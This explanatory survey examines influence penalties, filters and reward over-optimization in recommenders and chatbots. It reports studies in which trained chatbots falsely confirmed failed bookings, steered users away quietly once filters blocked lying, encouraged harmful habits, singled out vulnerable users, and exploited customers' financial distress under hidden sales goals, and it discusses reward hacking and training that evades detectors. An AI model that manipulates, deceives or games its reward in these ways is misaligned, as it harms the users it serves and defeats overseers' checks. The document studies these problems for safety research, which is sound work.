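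Recommendation has similar problems. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) notes that calibration, consistency and realism remain difficult. *SR-Agent* (2026) cites evidence that simulated users differ systematically from people in conversations about what to watch or buy.

Errors like these could bias an influence penalty in a predictable direction. A simulated user who never gets frustrated is unlikely to leave the site, or to click less to protect an opinion as Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's reactive users do. Simulated users who are too alike would also underrepresent the few people who respond most strongly. However, the tests on agent tasks, coding and writing measure how people behave during a task, not how using a system changes them, so a simulator could do well on all of them and still be wrong about influence.

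Combining simulators with different weaknesses may help. A study that tested coding and writing simulators took a first step toward closing the gap by pairing ones whose behaviors complemented each other. A designer could base the penalty on whichever simulator predicts the most influence, a form of worst-case planning. This would protect against errors that only some of the simulators make, but simulators built on similar language models may well make the same errors.

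## What happened when penalties and filters on influence were tried?

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues tested their influence penalty on simulated users. Researchers who build simulated users know the users' true preferences, so they can compare the estimated change in preferences with the real one, which nobody can do with people.

### A recommender that gains by moving people

In the simulation, preferences and items are points on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference, so it runs from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for opposite points. Users start with preferences around 130 degrees. After each slate of items, they tend to adopt preferences that would make them enjoy the items they now expect to see.

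Users choose most consistently near two points on the circle, and a recommender can get more engagement from people who choose consistently. The consistency of choices, β, is 1 at 80 degrees and 4 at 270 degrees. Under random recommendations, most users drift toward 80 degrees. A recommender gets more engagement by moving them to 270, although an item that perfectly suits a user at 270 is worth −0.77 to someone at 130 degrees and −0.98 to someone at 80. Carroll and colleagues chose this arrangement so that a recommender would act on its incentive to change people, and they note that real settings may not always be like this.

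They first trained recommenders directly on the simulated users. Short-sighted recommenders counted only the next pick, while long-horizon ones also counted later picks. The table gives average totals per user, and the last column is the sum of the other three, apart from rounding.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
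| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

With long-horizon training, the penalty raised the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05. It also cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30 percent. The paper calls this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

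The recommender was trained to raise the combined score, so the increase mainly shows that the training worked. The users' true preferences are better evidence of the penalty's effect. Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender moved these preferences into one small region far from where they began, while with it they stayed closer to both baselines.

The unpenalized short-sighted recommender also moved users toward the same region, though less strongly, so influence doesn't require planning. Adding the penalty to short-sighted training increased engagement. That may be luck, because a recommender that ignores later steps can lead users somewhere good or bad by accident. Carroll and colleagues describe its behavior as somewhat arbitrary.

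### The estimate compared with the truth

A company doesn't know its users' true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders inside the simulator they had learned from logs. They trained the simulator's network on 7,500 of their 10,000 logged histories, each ten steps long. They evaluated the long-horizon recommenders twice, once with the users' true preferences and once with the network's estimates.

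Their figures let us calculate D₁ + D₂, the sum of the distances from initial and natural preferences.

| Recommender | True D₁ + D₂ | Estimated D₁ + D₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the users, no penalty | 16.15 | 7.83 |
| Trained on the users, penalty | −0.22 | 1.39 |
| Trained in the simulator, no penalty | 15.87 | 12.30 |
| Trained in the simulator, penalty | 0.92 | 2.21 |

The estimator missed about half the influence of the unpenalized recommender trained on the users, and more than a fifth of the influence of the one trained in the simulator. For the simulator-trained recommender, most of the error came from the natural baseline. The estimate of D₂ was 5.01 against a true 8.23, while the estimate of D₁ was nearly right, at 7.29 against 7.64. Even so, both unpenalized recommenders had much higher estimates than the penalized ones, so a designer would have known which to worry about.

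The penalized recommender trained in the simulator had a true distance lower than its estimate, and 94 percent lower than the true distance of the unpenalized recommender trained the same way. This test therefore shows no Goodharting of the penalty, in which training would have exploited the estimator's errors to produce a low estimate and a high true distance.

The combined scores give one faint hint of this. The penalized recommender trained in the simulator had a higher estimated score than the one trained on the users (15.15 against 14.87) but a lower true score (15.52 against 16.05). Training against a model tends to produce this kind of reversal. The gaps are small, though, and might not appear in another pair of training runs.

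The "true" distances use the same formula as the estimated ones, so the comparison tests only whether the network predicted preferences well. It can't reveal influence that D doesn't measure.

### Why six slates make an easy test

The trained recommenders could choose among only six slates, each a broad spread of content centered on a different part of the circle. A site that picks five stories from 1,000 has more than 8 trillion possible slates. One of them may change people in a way the estimator fails to predict, and training might find it. With only six slates, there are few chances for such an error.

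The estimator's training data also included all six, which were among the 72 kinds of targeted slate in the logs. Based on the proportions in the paper, each kind should appear there about 625 times. The recommender could still arrange the six in new orders, with about 60 million possible over ten steps, but this gave it little opportunity to make the estimator predict wrongly. A simulated user's next preferences depend only on their current preferences and the latest slate, so a network that has learned the individual steps can predict a new sequence fairly well.

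The logs probably contained few users near 270 degrees, because most users drift the other way under random recommendations. That would explain why the estimator did worst on the recommenders that moved users there. The penalty discouraged such movement and so kept the recommender within the range where there was plenty of data, much as the cap did in the crime-story example.

Each training run took less than 30 minutes on a laptop. The experiment shows that the penalty can work when the search is small and the logs cover it well. It provides little evidence about a recommender with millions of items and far more training.

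### Chatbots trained for approval

In a 2024 study of chatbots, Williams and Carroll tested filters instead of an influence penalty. Most of their results come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that is long outdated.

In each round of training, the chatbot held conversations with simulated users, and a language model playing the user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on both groups and repeated the process. There were four settings:

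- *Therapy talk.* The user describes a problem such as drinking or gambling and wants encouragement to continue. The chatbot learned to provide it.
- *Booking assistance.* The user wants to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the error and tends to give a poor rating if the chatbot mentions it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of booking, or to carry on as though it had never tried.
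- *Action advice.* The user is wondering whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Users who go ahead enjoy it, which can raise their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks and make the harmful choice more likely.
- *Political questions.* The user asks a question that reveals their politics. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the view.

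Before this training, the chatbot behaved acceptably in almost every case outside action advice. During training, harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Williams and Carroll found similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. They also optimized over conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than one or two steps did.

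The researchers acknowledge that some of this is unrealistic. Real booking tools usually work, and people who take up harmful habits don't reliably enjoy them. No real users took part, partly because the experiment would have exposed them to manipulation. Researchers can more safely measure a finished chatbot's effects on people, as Akbulut and colleagues did when they gave participants decisions with real stakes. Training a chatbot on real reactions is riskier because it means letting the chatbot try harmful tactics on people.

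### How the chatbot found vulnerable users

Williams and Carroll argue that only a few users need to resemble the simulated ones for the problem to matter. To test this, they divided the therapy-talk users into vulnerable users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and others, who preferred good advice. The chatbot received notes about each user, suggesting that the vulnerable ones were gullible or overdependent and the others independent. These notes let the chatbot single out vulnerable users even when they were only 2 percent of the total.

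Hiding the notes about gullibility would not have prevented this. In a follow-up experiment in which half the users were vulnerable, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the red group, and learned faster than when the notes described people as gullible. Williams and Carroll suggest that the word "gullible" may make a safety-trained model more careful.

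In another version, the two groups began with identical information, so the chatbot had to tell them apart by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of conversations with other users. Because it couldn't be sure who was vulnerable, it also behaved harmfully toward some people who didn't reward it for doing so.

### What the filters stopped

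To prevent these behaviors, Williams and Carroll had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff. In a fourth version, they kept the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was consistently the best.

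In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings. Instead, the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Steering was one of several tactics it used without the filter, but with the filter it became the way to avoid both a bad rating and a veto. Steering is probably also harder to detect than lying. Users will eventually discover that they have no ticket if a confirmation was false, but they may never learn that the booking tool failed if they have decided to stay at home.

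In this task, the filter passed much of the steering as acceptable conversation, even though it had access to the failed bookings and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. It also passed many harmful conversations in the action advice task.

In therapy talk and political questions, filtering failed in a different way. The filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. Even a filter that judges nearly every example correctly can leave a pattern that training amplifies.

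Williams and Carroll also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behavior, even when those examples made up 75 percent of the data.

### How a filter differs from an influence penalty

A filter removes conversations based on how they look, while an influence penalty is based on an estimate of their effect on the person. The chatbot learns nothing from a conversation that a filter discards, but a penalty lowers the conversation's score and so makes similar ones less likely. The version that reused vetoed conversations as bad examples was closer to a penalty in this respect, but it still depended on how conversations looked.

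Suppose users give an average rating of 3 when the chatbot admits the error, 6 when it steers them out of the trip, and 8 when it falsely confirms the booking. If a filter removes every false confirmation, steering becomes the highest-rated behavior. A penalty on changes in preferences would apply to steering, because the user now wants the trip less. If the penalty subtracts 4 points, steering scores 2, which is less than admitting the error. But a false confirmation changes what the user believes, not how much they want to travel, so it still scores 8. Using this penalty instead of the filter would therefore stop the steering but bring back the false confirmations.

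Using both would make honesty better than either tactic. But the chatbot might then act as though it had never tried to book and ask for more details, without lying outright or changing what the user wants.

The booking result is therefore an example of relocation, but it did not directly test an influence penalty. Whether an influence penalty would have the same result depends on which tactics its estimator responds to.

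### Benchmarks that barely changed

Williams and Carroll also ran their harmful chatbots through standard tests of toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Scores often stayed about the same as before training, even for chatbots trained entirely on users who rewarded harm. When only 2 percent of the therapy-talk users were vulnerable, the differences disappeared. Mixing in safety examples improved the chatbot's scores on these tests, but it still behaved harmfully in therapy talk.

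The harmful behavior carried over to situations not used in training. The chatbot trained on action advice also lied consistently about bookings, a task it had never been trained on. The benchmarks missed this behavior because they didn't include the situations where it appeared.

The chatbot's reasoning was more revealing but hard to interpret. When Williams and Carroll asked a trained chatbot to write private notes before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Quite often, it also showed a willingness to manipulate the user for that supposed benefit. Such notes may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion about intent.

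A detector used in training can be equally uninformative. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) found that systems trained against a detector can behave very differently even when their readings are similarly low.

### Later experiments

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) is the closest thing to a replication of the chatbot experiment. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens adapted three of the four settings, leaving out booking, and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful behavior. They chose models that were old by 2026 because researchers had already tested them on many safety benchmarks.

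Harmful targeting appeared again, but its relationship to model size varied by setting. Larger models showed less of it in therapy talk (rank correlation −0.84) but more in action advice (0.81) and political questions (0.72). In further tests, the difference depended on details such as whether the instructions cast the chatbot as a therapist and whether it had to infer who was vulnerable. In therapy talk, many of the larger models' highest-rated replies were safe, because a chatbot could also please users through its tone or by personalizing its advice.

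The training method may matter as well. Williams and Carroll selected the best conversations from a large pool, so a rare harmful reply could enter training if it earned a high rating. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, which mostly reinforces what the model already tends to write. A safety-trained model rarely writes harmful replies, so this method gives it some protection. But the protection isn't permanent. In one model with 4 billion parameters, harmful targeting did not increase during the first half of training, then rose sharply past the levels in two smaller models.

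Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would become harmful. The exception was a sycophancy test. Models that did better on it before training showed less harmful targeting in action advice, with a correlation of −0.87. This is consistent with the 2024 result, because a test can predict which models are at risk even if it does not detect the harm after training. Eshuijs and colleagues did not test filters or penalties.

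Newer models can also target vulnerable people when a business gives them a reason to. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models hidden sales goals that conflicted with the advice they would otherwise have given. In one example, a customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. Without the hidden goal, the assistant recommended the refund every time. When told to promote the voucher, it used the customer's tight finances as a reason to choose the voucher. Fourteen models pursued the hidden goals, and 12 used customers' distress or financial strain to do so. GPT-6.1-sol was the exception, pursuing them in at most 2.1 percent of replies.

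That study suggests how well a filter might work, though it involved no training against one. Language models without special training averaged at most 62 percent accuracy at recognizing replies that exploited a vulnerability, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These models included GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash, both much newer than the model that Williams and Carroll used. Detectors trained for the task reached 79 percent, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data. A filter built on either would probably let many manipulative replies into training.

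Changing the penalty during training gave a more encouraging result. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model as a counselor, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences between replies. Every five steps, another language model looked for undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to favor, and could add one to a list. A reply then lost 0.5 points for each listed habit it contained.

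Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while quality on a separate counseling benchmark eventually fell. Late in training, the benchmark score was 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 without them. Training with the penalties still gave better results when a different language model graded the conversations. The reward model's final score was slightly lower with the penalties, at 0.92 instead of 1.00.

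Correcting the reward model only once did not work as well as updating the penalties during training. Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model with about 15,000 new comparisons that favored replies without the listed habits. Training still raised the retrained model's score at the expense of quality, mostly through different habits. Updating the penalties during training helps against new habits, but only after they appear. For example, replies beginning with "Okay" became more common with or without this method until a penalty covered them.

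These penalties apply to habits visible in the text, not to changes in the patient. An AI counselor could gradually make a patient dependent on it through replies that each seem helpful, and the model checking for bad habits might find no new ones to add to the list.

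## Does the penalty hold when optimization gets stronger?

A penalty can keep reducing influence as optimization gets stronger, but estimated influence tends to fall faster than actual influence. The size of the gap depends mostly on the estimator's errors. If very large errors are rare enough, stronger optimization still reduces actual influence. Otherwise, it eventually finds policies whose estimates are low almost entirely because of error.

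Optimization strength is how thoroughly training searches for high-scoring behavior. A designer can increase it by trying more candidate policies, giving each policy more possible actions, or counting rewards over a longer period. A company also increases it when it trains several complete systems and keeps the best one. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 test of the penalty used six slates, which is very little optimization by these standards.

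### Picking the lowest estimate

Suppose a designer compares policies that would all influence readers equally, using an estimator whose errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The designer picks the policy with the lowest estimate, and that estimate is probably too low. On average, the lowest of 10 estimates is about 1.5 below the true value, the lowest of 100 is 2.5 below, and the lowest of 1,000 is 3.2 below. Comparing more policies therefore tends to lower the chosen estimate without reducing the influence on readers.

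Real policies differ in how much they influence people. If true influence also varies with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the errors, the search does some good:

| Policies tried | Average apparent reduction | Average real reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Half of the apparent reduction is real, however many policies the designer tries. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general formula. When the true values and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the real share is the variance of the true values divided by that variance plus the variance of the errors. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, only a fifth of the reduction would be real.

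Under these assumptions, the penalty still holds when optimization gets stronger, but with diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 policies to a million raises the real reduction only from 2.3 to 3.4. A designer who knew both variances could estimate the real reduction by multiplying the apparent reduction by the real share.

### When large errors are more common

Very large errors almost never happen under a bell curve. They are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are one example.

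Suppose true influence still follows a bell curve, but the estimator's errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom. Typical errors are about as large as before. The next table shows how far below average a policy's true influence is likely to be, given its estimate.

| Estimate below average by | Expected real reduction, bell-shaped errors | Expected real reduction, heavy-tailed errors |
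|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a policy that looks 20 units better than average is probably worse than one that looks 3 units better. A policy's true influence almost never differs from the average by anywhere near 20 units, so such an estimate nearly always comes from one very large error about an ordinary policy.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then as selection for extreme scores becomes stricter, the expected true value returns to what it would have been without selection. If the errors have light enough tails and the true values have no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit. Only the first, discouraging result carries over fully to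 an influence penalty, because influence can't fall below zero.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two publicly available reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. The scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that would fool the larger model, but using their best example 1 percent of the time would have raised the average score only slightly, by less than 0.03. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts, and a shift estimator may make different kinds of errors than a reward model.

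Limiting the range of the estimate provides some protection. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the value of an item runs from −1 to 1, so the distance D can't go below −2 at any step or below −20 over ten steps. A designer could also treat negative values of D as zero. A policy could then gain at most the penalty on its actual influence from an underestimate, though that could still be a large gain if the policy has a lot of influence.

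Light tails aren't sufficient if the errors depend on the true values. Kwa and colleagues give an example that we can restate in terms of influence. An estimator is exactly right about any policy whose true influence is more than 1 unit from the average. For all other policies, its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest estimates then come from errors about fairly ordinary policies, and the expected real reduction approaches 1 unit, however low the estimate goes. (The paper gives this limit as zero, apparently by mistake.)

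Majka and El-Mhamdi work through a case in which the goal gets worse as the measure improves. The goal deteriorates faster when the errors have a lighter tail, because of how the errors depend on the goal. To predict what optimization will do, a designer therefore needs to know which policies the estimator gets wrong, as well as how often large errors occur.

### Selecting among whole systems

Even if a designer makes every learner short-sighted, selecting among the learners can still produce long-term influence. Krueger and colleagues showed this with population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate.

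In the two-number problem, learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never made the bad forecast that would make the next round easier. With population-based training and a large population, they often did. A larger population is more likely to include a learner that happens to benefit from making the bad forecast, and shorter intervals between selection steps mean more opportunities for that learner to be copied.

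Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a game that each learner plays against its own past self. Defecting adds half a point in the current round but subtracts a full point from the next, so always cooperating averages 0 points per round and always defecting averages −0.5. Learners that count only the current round should defect, and they did when trained without population-based training. Population-based training often made them cooperate, which means giving up reward now to improve future conditions.

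One short-sighted method, Q-learning, did this without any selection. It keeps a running estimate of each action's value, and in three of five runs it ended up cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. The learner usually repeated its previous action, so it tended to cooperate just after cooperating, when rewards were higher. It attributed those rewards to its current action.

The researchers then used their simulated news site to train groups of 20 recommenders, selecting for accuracy every ten steps. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster, and it increased the total change in interests. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, however, selection increased the change in interests only above 60 percent accuracy. Below that, selection reduced it, so a designer who tested only weak recommenders would have concluded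 that selection was making them safer.

The 60 percent threshold is specific to this simulation, which the researchers built so that recommendations always change readers to some extent. They also found that the results depend on the audience changing faster than individual interests do.

These experiments didn't include an influence penalty, but they suggest one way such a penalty could fail. Suppose a company trains 20 recommenders with a penalty and releases the one that gets the most engagement in a live test. Their engagement varies for two independent reasons, the quality of their predictions and the influence that the penalty failed to remove, each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the winner's engagement will be 2.6 units above the mean, with half of that lead coming from influence. To avoid this, the company would have to apply the penalty when choosing the winner as well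 as during training.

### Longer horizons

A longer horizon gives a system time for slower kinds of influence and more time to benefit from them. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues considered a case where a person has two possible sets of preferences and a system can permanently replace the original set with the other. The result of every action is certain, and the system maximizes the person's satisfaction as they feel it at each moment. They proved that if average satisfaction in the long run can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, every optimal policy over a sufficiently long horizon makes the change.

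A longer planning horizon can make influence worthwhile because the system loses a limited number of points by changing someone, while the benefit keeps accumulating. Suppose it loses 100 points once and then gains 5 extra points per step. It breaks even after 20 steps. A one-time penalty of 200 points delays this to 60 steps but doesn't prevent it. A penalty of 6 points per step makes influence a net loss over any horizon, so a penalty like D, which counts a changed preference at every step, is better suited to long horizons. But if the estimator detects only half of the change, the penalty falls to 3 points per step, and the system breaks even after 50 steps. The same estimator would be good enough for a system that plans only 40 steps ahead.

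A longer horizon can also discourage influence. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender whose readers enjoy clickbait at first but then lose trust in the site. A recommender that counts only the next step always shows clickbait to readers who still trust the site. One that looks further ahead accounts for the lost trust. With a two-step horizon, for instance, the best policy is to show ordinary news first and clickbait second, when the lost trust can no longer affect a later step. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

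### Evidence from reward models

Much of the experimental evidence on stronger optimization comes from training chatbots against reward models. Like a shift estimator, a reward model is a learned substitute for something hard to measure in people. The comparison is imperfect because a reward model predicts what people will like, while a shift estimator predicts how they will change.

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges so they could measure the true score at every stage, and they trained smaller reward models on its judgments. As they optimized against a smaller model, its score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. Independent, normally distributed errors in the smaller model's scores could not have caused that fall. The researchers mainly attribute it to answers unlike any in the smaller model's training data.

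For the method of generating n answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, they found that

true gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the original. For this method, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. They chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

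The formula puts the peak at half the value of d at which the gain disappears, and so at a quarter of the KL divergence. If the true gain disappears when a designer generates 8,100 answers, it peaked at about 19 answers. Most of the decline can therefore happen over amounts of search that a developer might consider routine. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports a later result that this kind of rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods.

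More data delays the problem, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that the true gain can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The proof assumes independent, bell-shaped true scores. When data are the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit by only about 40 percent. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak true gain grew roughly as the formula predicts.

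The formula also suggests that the amount of optimization, K, should grow in line with the logarithm of pM, because further optimization can't raise the limit and may exploit errors. When a designer picks the best of n answers, n can therefore grow roughly in proportion to the amount of data, so a company with ten times as much relevant data could reasonably try about ten times as many candidates. If shift estimators behave similarly, a company that expands its search a thousandfold while collecting only twice as much data about its users would risk choosing answers that exploit the estimator's errors.

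A more capable model doesn't necessarily exploit errors more. Gao and colleagues found similar over-optimization in models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained on medical questions with a weak automatic grader. As training continued, the proportion of newly credited points that failed a stricter check grew at similar rates for all three.

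Other studies found an advantage for more capable models. In *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, weak and strong models both did very well on the visible tests, but the strong models did much better on the hidden ones. Even the strongest still had some gap between their visible and hidden scores. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters still had a reward-hacking rate of 11.9 percent under the better of two reward designs.

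Gao and colleagues caution that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the trends might not hold for systems that can. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyze the extreme case of a system that knows exactly how its environment works and maximizes a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. They prove that the result can stay above a chosen safety threshold only if the objective contains a minimum amount of information about what its designer wants.

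That minimum depends on how likely a capable system would be to achieve any particular outcome if it tried. Suppose this chance is at most one in a million, the safety threshold is 0.5, and optimizing an unrelated objective would typically give a value of about 0.01. The objective must then contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about the designer's wishes. If the chance is one in a trillion, the minimum is 2.3 trillion bits. An influence penalty based on outcomes would be part of this objective, so it would help only to the extent that it supplied some of the missing information.

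The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of others. An extension allows perfect generalization within groups of outcomes but none between groups. People's objections to influence probably follow more of a pattern than either version assumes. A recommender that can only choose stories also has far less control over outcomes than the systems Marklund and colleagues consider.

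### Ways to limit the damage

A designer who distrusts the estimate might give the penalty more weight. Suppose that task performance, true influence and the estimator's errors vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the designer picks the policy with the best training score out of 1,000. Raising the weight from 1 to 3 increases the average real reduction in influence from 1.9 to 2.2, but cuts the average gain in task performance from 1.9 to 0.7. At both weights, half of the apparent reduction in influence is error. A heavier penalty can also increase influence through unseen channels, as it did in the two-channel model when the channels were substitutes.

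*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar result for penalizing a single visible feature. A correction for the length of a chatbot's answers did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

A very heavy penalty can undo the benefit of a longer planning horizon, because baseline preferences determine almost all of the recommender's score. In the clickbait case, these are the preferences of a reader who still trusts the site. That reader likes clickbait, so clickbait scores well at every step, no matter how far ahead the recommender plans.

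Keeping the new policy close to a trusted one works better if large errors are rare. Kwa and colleagues proved that, with heavy-tailed errors, no limit on KL divergence is tight enough. Suppose the estimator underrates an output's influence by more than t units with probability 1/t³. It then underrates one output in a million by more than 100 units. A policy that produces such outputs 1 percent of the time lowers its average estimated influence by about 1 unit or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. With outputs underrated by more than 10,000 units, the policy can produce them only once in 10,000 times and get at least the same benefit, and the divergence falls to about 0.002.

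A limit on how much more likely any output can become would prevent this, because the 1 percent policy makes its chosen outputs 10,000 times more likely than before. If no output could become more than ten times as likely, the average underestimate could grow no more than tenfold. The limit would also exclude useful outputs that the trusted policy rarely produced. If the trusted policy is last year's recommender, staying close to it also preserves whatever influence that recommender had.

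Marklund and colleagues prove that a suitable amount of optimization can produce real gains even when the objective contains little information. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Their proof doesn't help a designer find a suitable amount.

Stopping training early has the same difficulty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early, and neither helps much unless the designer knows when the true score peaks. The estimate can't show this because it keeps improving after the peak. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a more promising signal, called the self-gap. The stopping point it gave was exactly right for two models and 75 training steps too early for the third. Stopping there lost at most 0.13 percent of the best true score, compared with up to 1.81 percent when the researchers relied on the training grader.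 A designer would need an equally good signal for influence, and some influence may not appear until long after training ends.

Another option is to penalize an upper estimate of influence, so that a policy doesn't benefit from uncertainty. Suppose the estimator puts one policy's influence at 2, with a standard error of 0.5, and another's at 1, with a standard error of 3. The second has the lower estimate, but adding two standard errors raises the estimates to 3 and 7, so the designer would choose the first. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this kind of pessimism to picking the best of several chatbot answers. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier findings that pessimism, or combining several reward models, can reduce the harm from over-optimization.

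Like planning for the worst case, this changes the decision only if uncertainty differs between policies. In the example with 1,000 policies, every estimate was equally uncertain, so the designer would still have chosen the same policy. It also requires a reliable measure of the estimator's uncertainty. A designer might measure uncertainty by how much the results of several estimators differ, but influence through a channel that none of them covers won't make their results differ.

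## Would removing the incentive to influence people avoid the problem?

Removing the incentive would avoid part of the problem. An influence penalty leaves the reward for influence in place and subtracts an amount based on estimated influence, so any influence that the estimator misses still raises the score. If influence didn't raise the score, the system would gain nothing by hiding it. But a system can change people as a by-product of doing something else, and designers can remove only the incentives they know about.

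### Following the reward back to the decision

Researchers look for such incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node represents the system's decision, another its reward, and the rest parts of the world. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) proves that a system making a single decision can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the reward. If a system chooses stories and is rewarded for clicks, readers' opinions lie on such a path when the stories affect opinions and opinions affect clicks.

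*Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this an instrumental control incentive. The test is to imagine that the system takes its best action but readers' opinions turn out as they would have under a different action. If the expected reward changes, the system has an incentive to control opinions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention and proves that a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its reward.

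Cutting the path therefore removes the incentive. Carey and colleagues suggested scoring a recommender on the clicks it would get if readers kept their original opinions. A comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), Armstrong and Gorman's critique of this proposal, shows the difference the proposal makes with the example of a site that offers a visitor five links in turn. The visitor leaves after declining one. Visitors click a link about cats 50 percent of the time and a link about pandas 40 percent of the time, but anyone who reads one panda post will click every later panda link.

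| Links offered | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if opinions never changed |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A recommender trained on actual clicks offers pandas, and one trained on the last column offers cats. The designer needs a model of how people would click if they still held their original opinions, but never has to measure how much anyone's opinion of pandas has changed. Carey and colleagues suggested learning this model by showing each user a single post. That would leave far less data for training, as noted in the same comment.

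### A default course for people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extended the idea to systems that act over many steps. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Training then scores each action as though the delicate part had followed a default course:

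ordinary score = E[U(a, Zₐ)]

path-specific score = E[U(a, Z₀)]

Here U is the total reward, a is the action, Zₐ is the course the delicate part takes after that action, and Z₀ is its default course. An action can still raise the score in other ways, but not by changing Z.

According to Farquhar and colleagues, the most principled default is to simulate how people would change under some trusted policy. Random recommendations could serve as that policy, as they do for natural preferences. A designer who can't run this simulation can use a rule for how people usually change, or hold the delicate part at its current value. The default must not depend on the action, even indirectly, because that would reopen the path. It also must not depend on the policy being trained, because the standard proofs that training converges would no longer apply.

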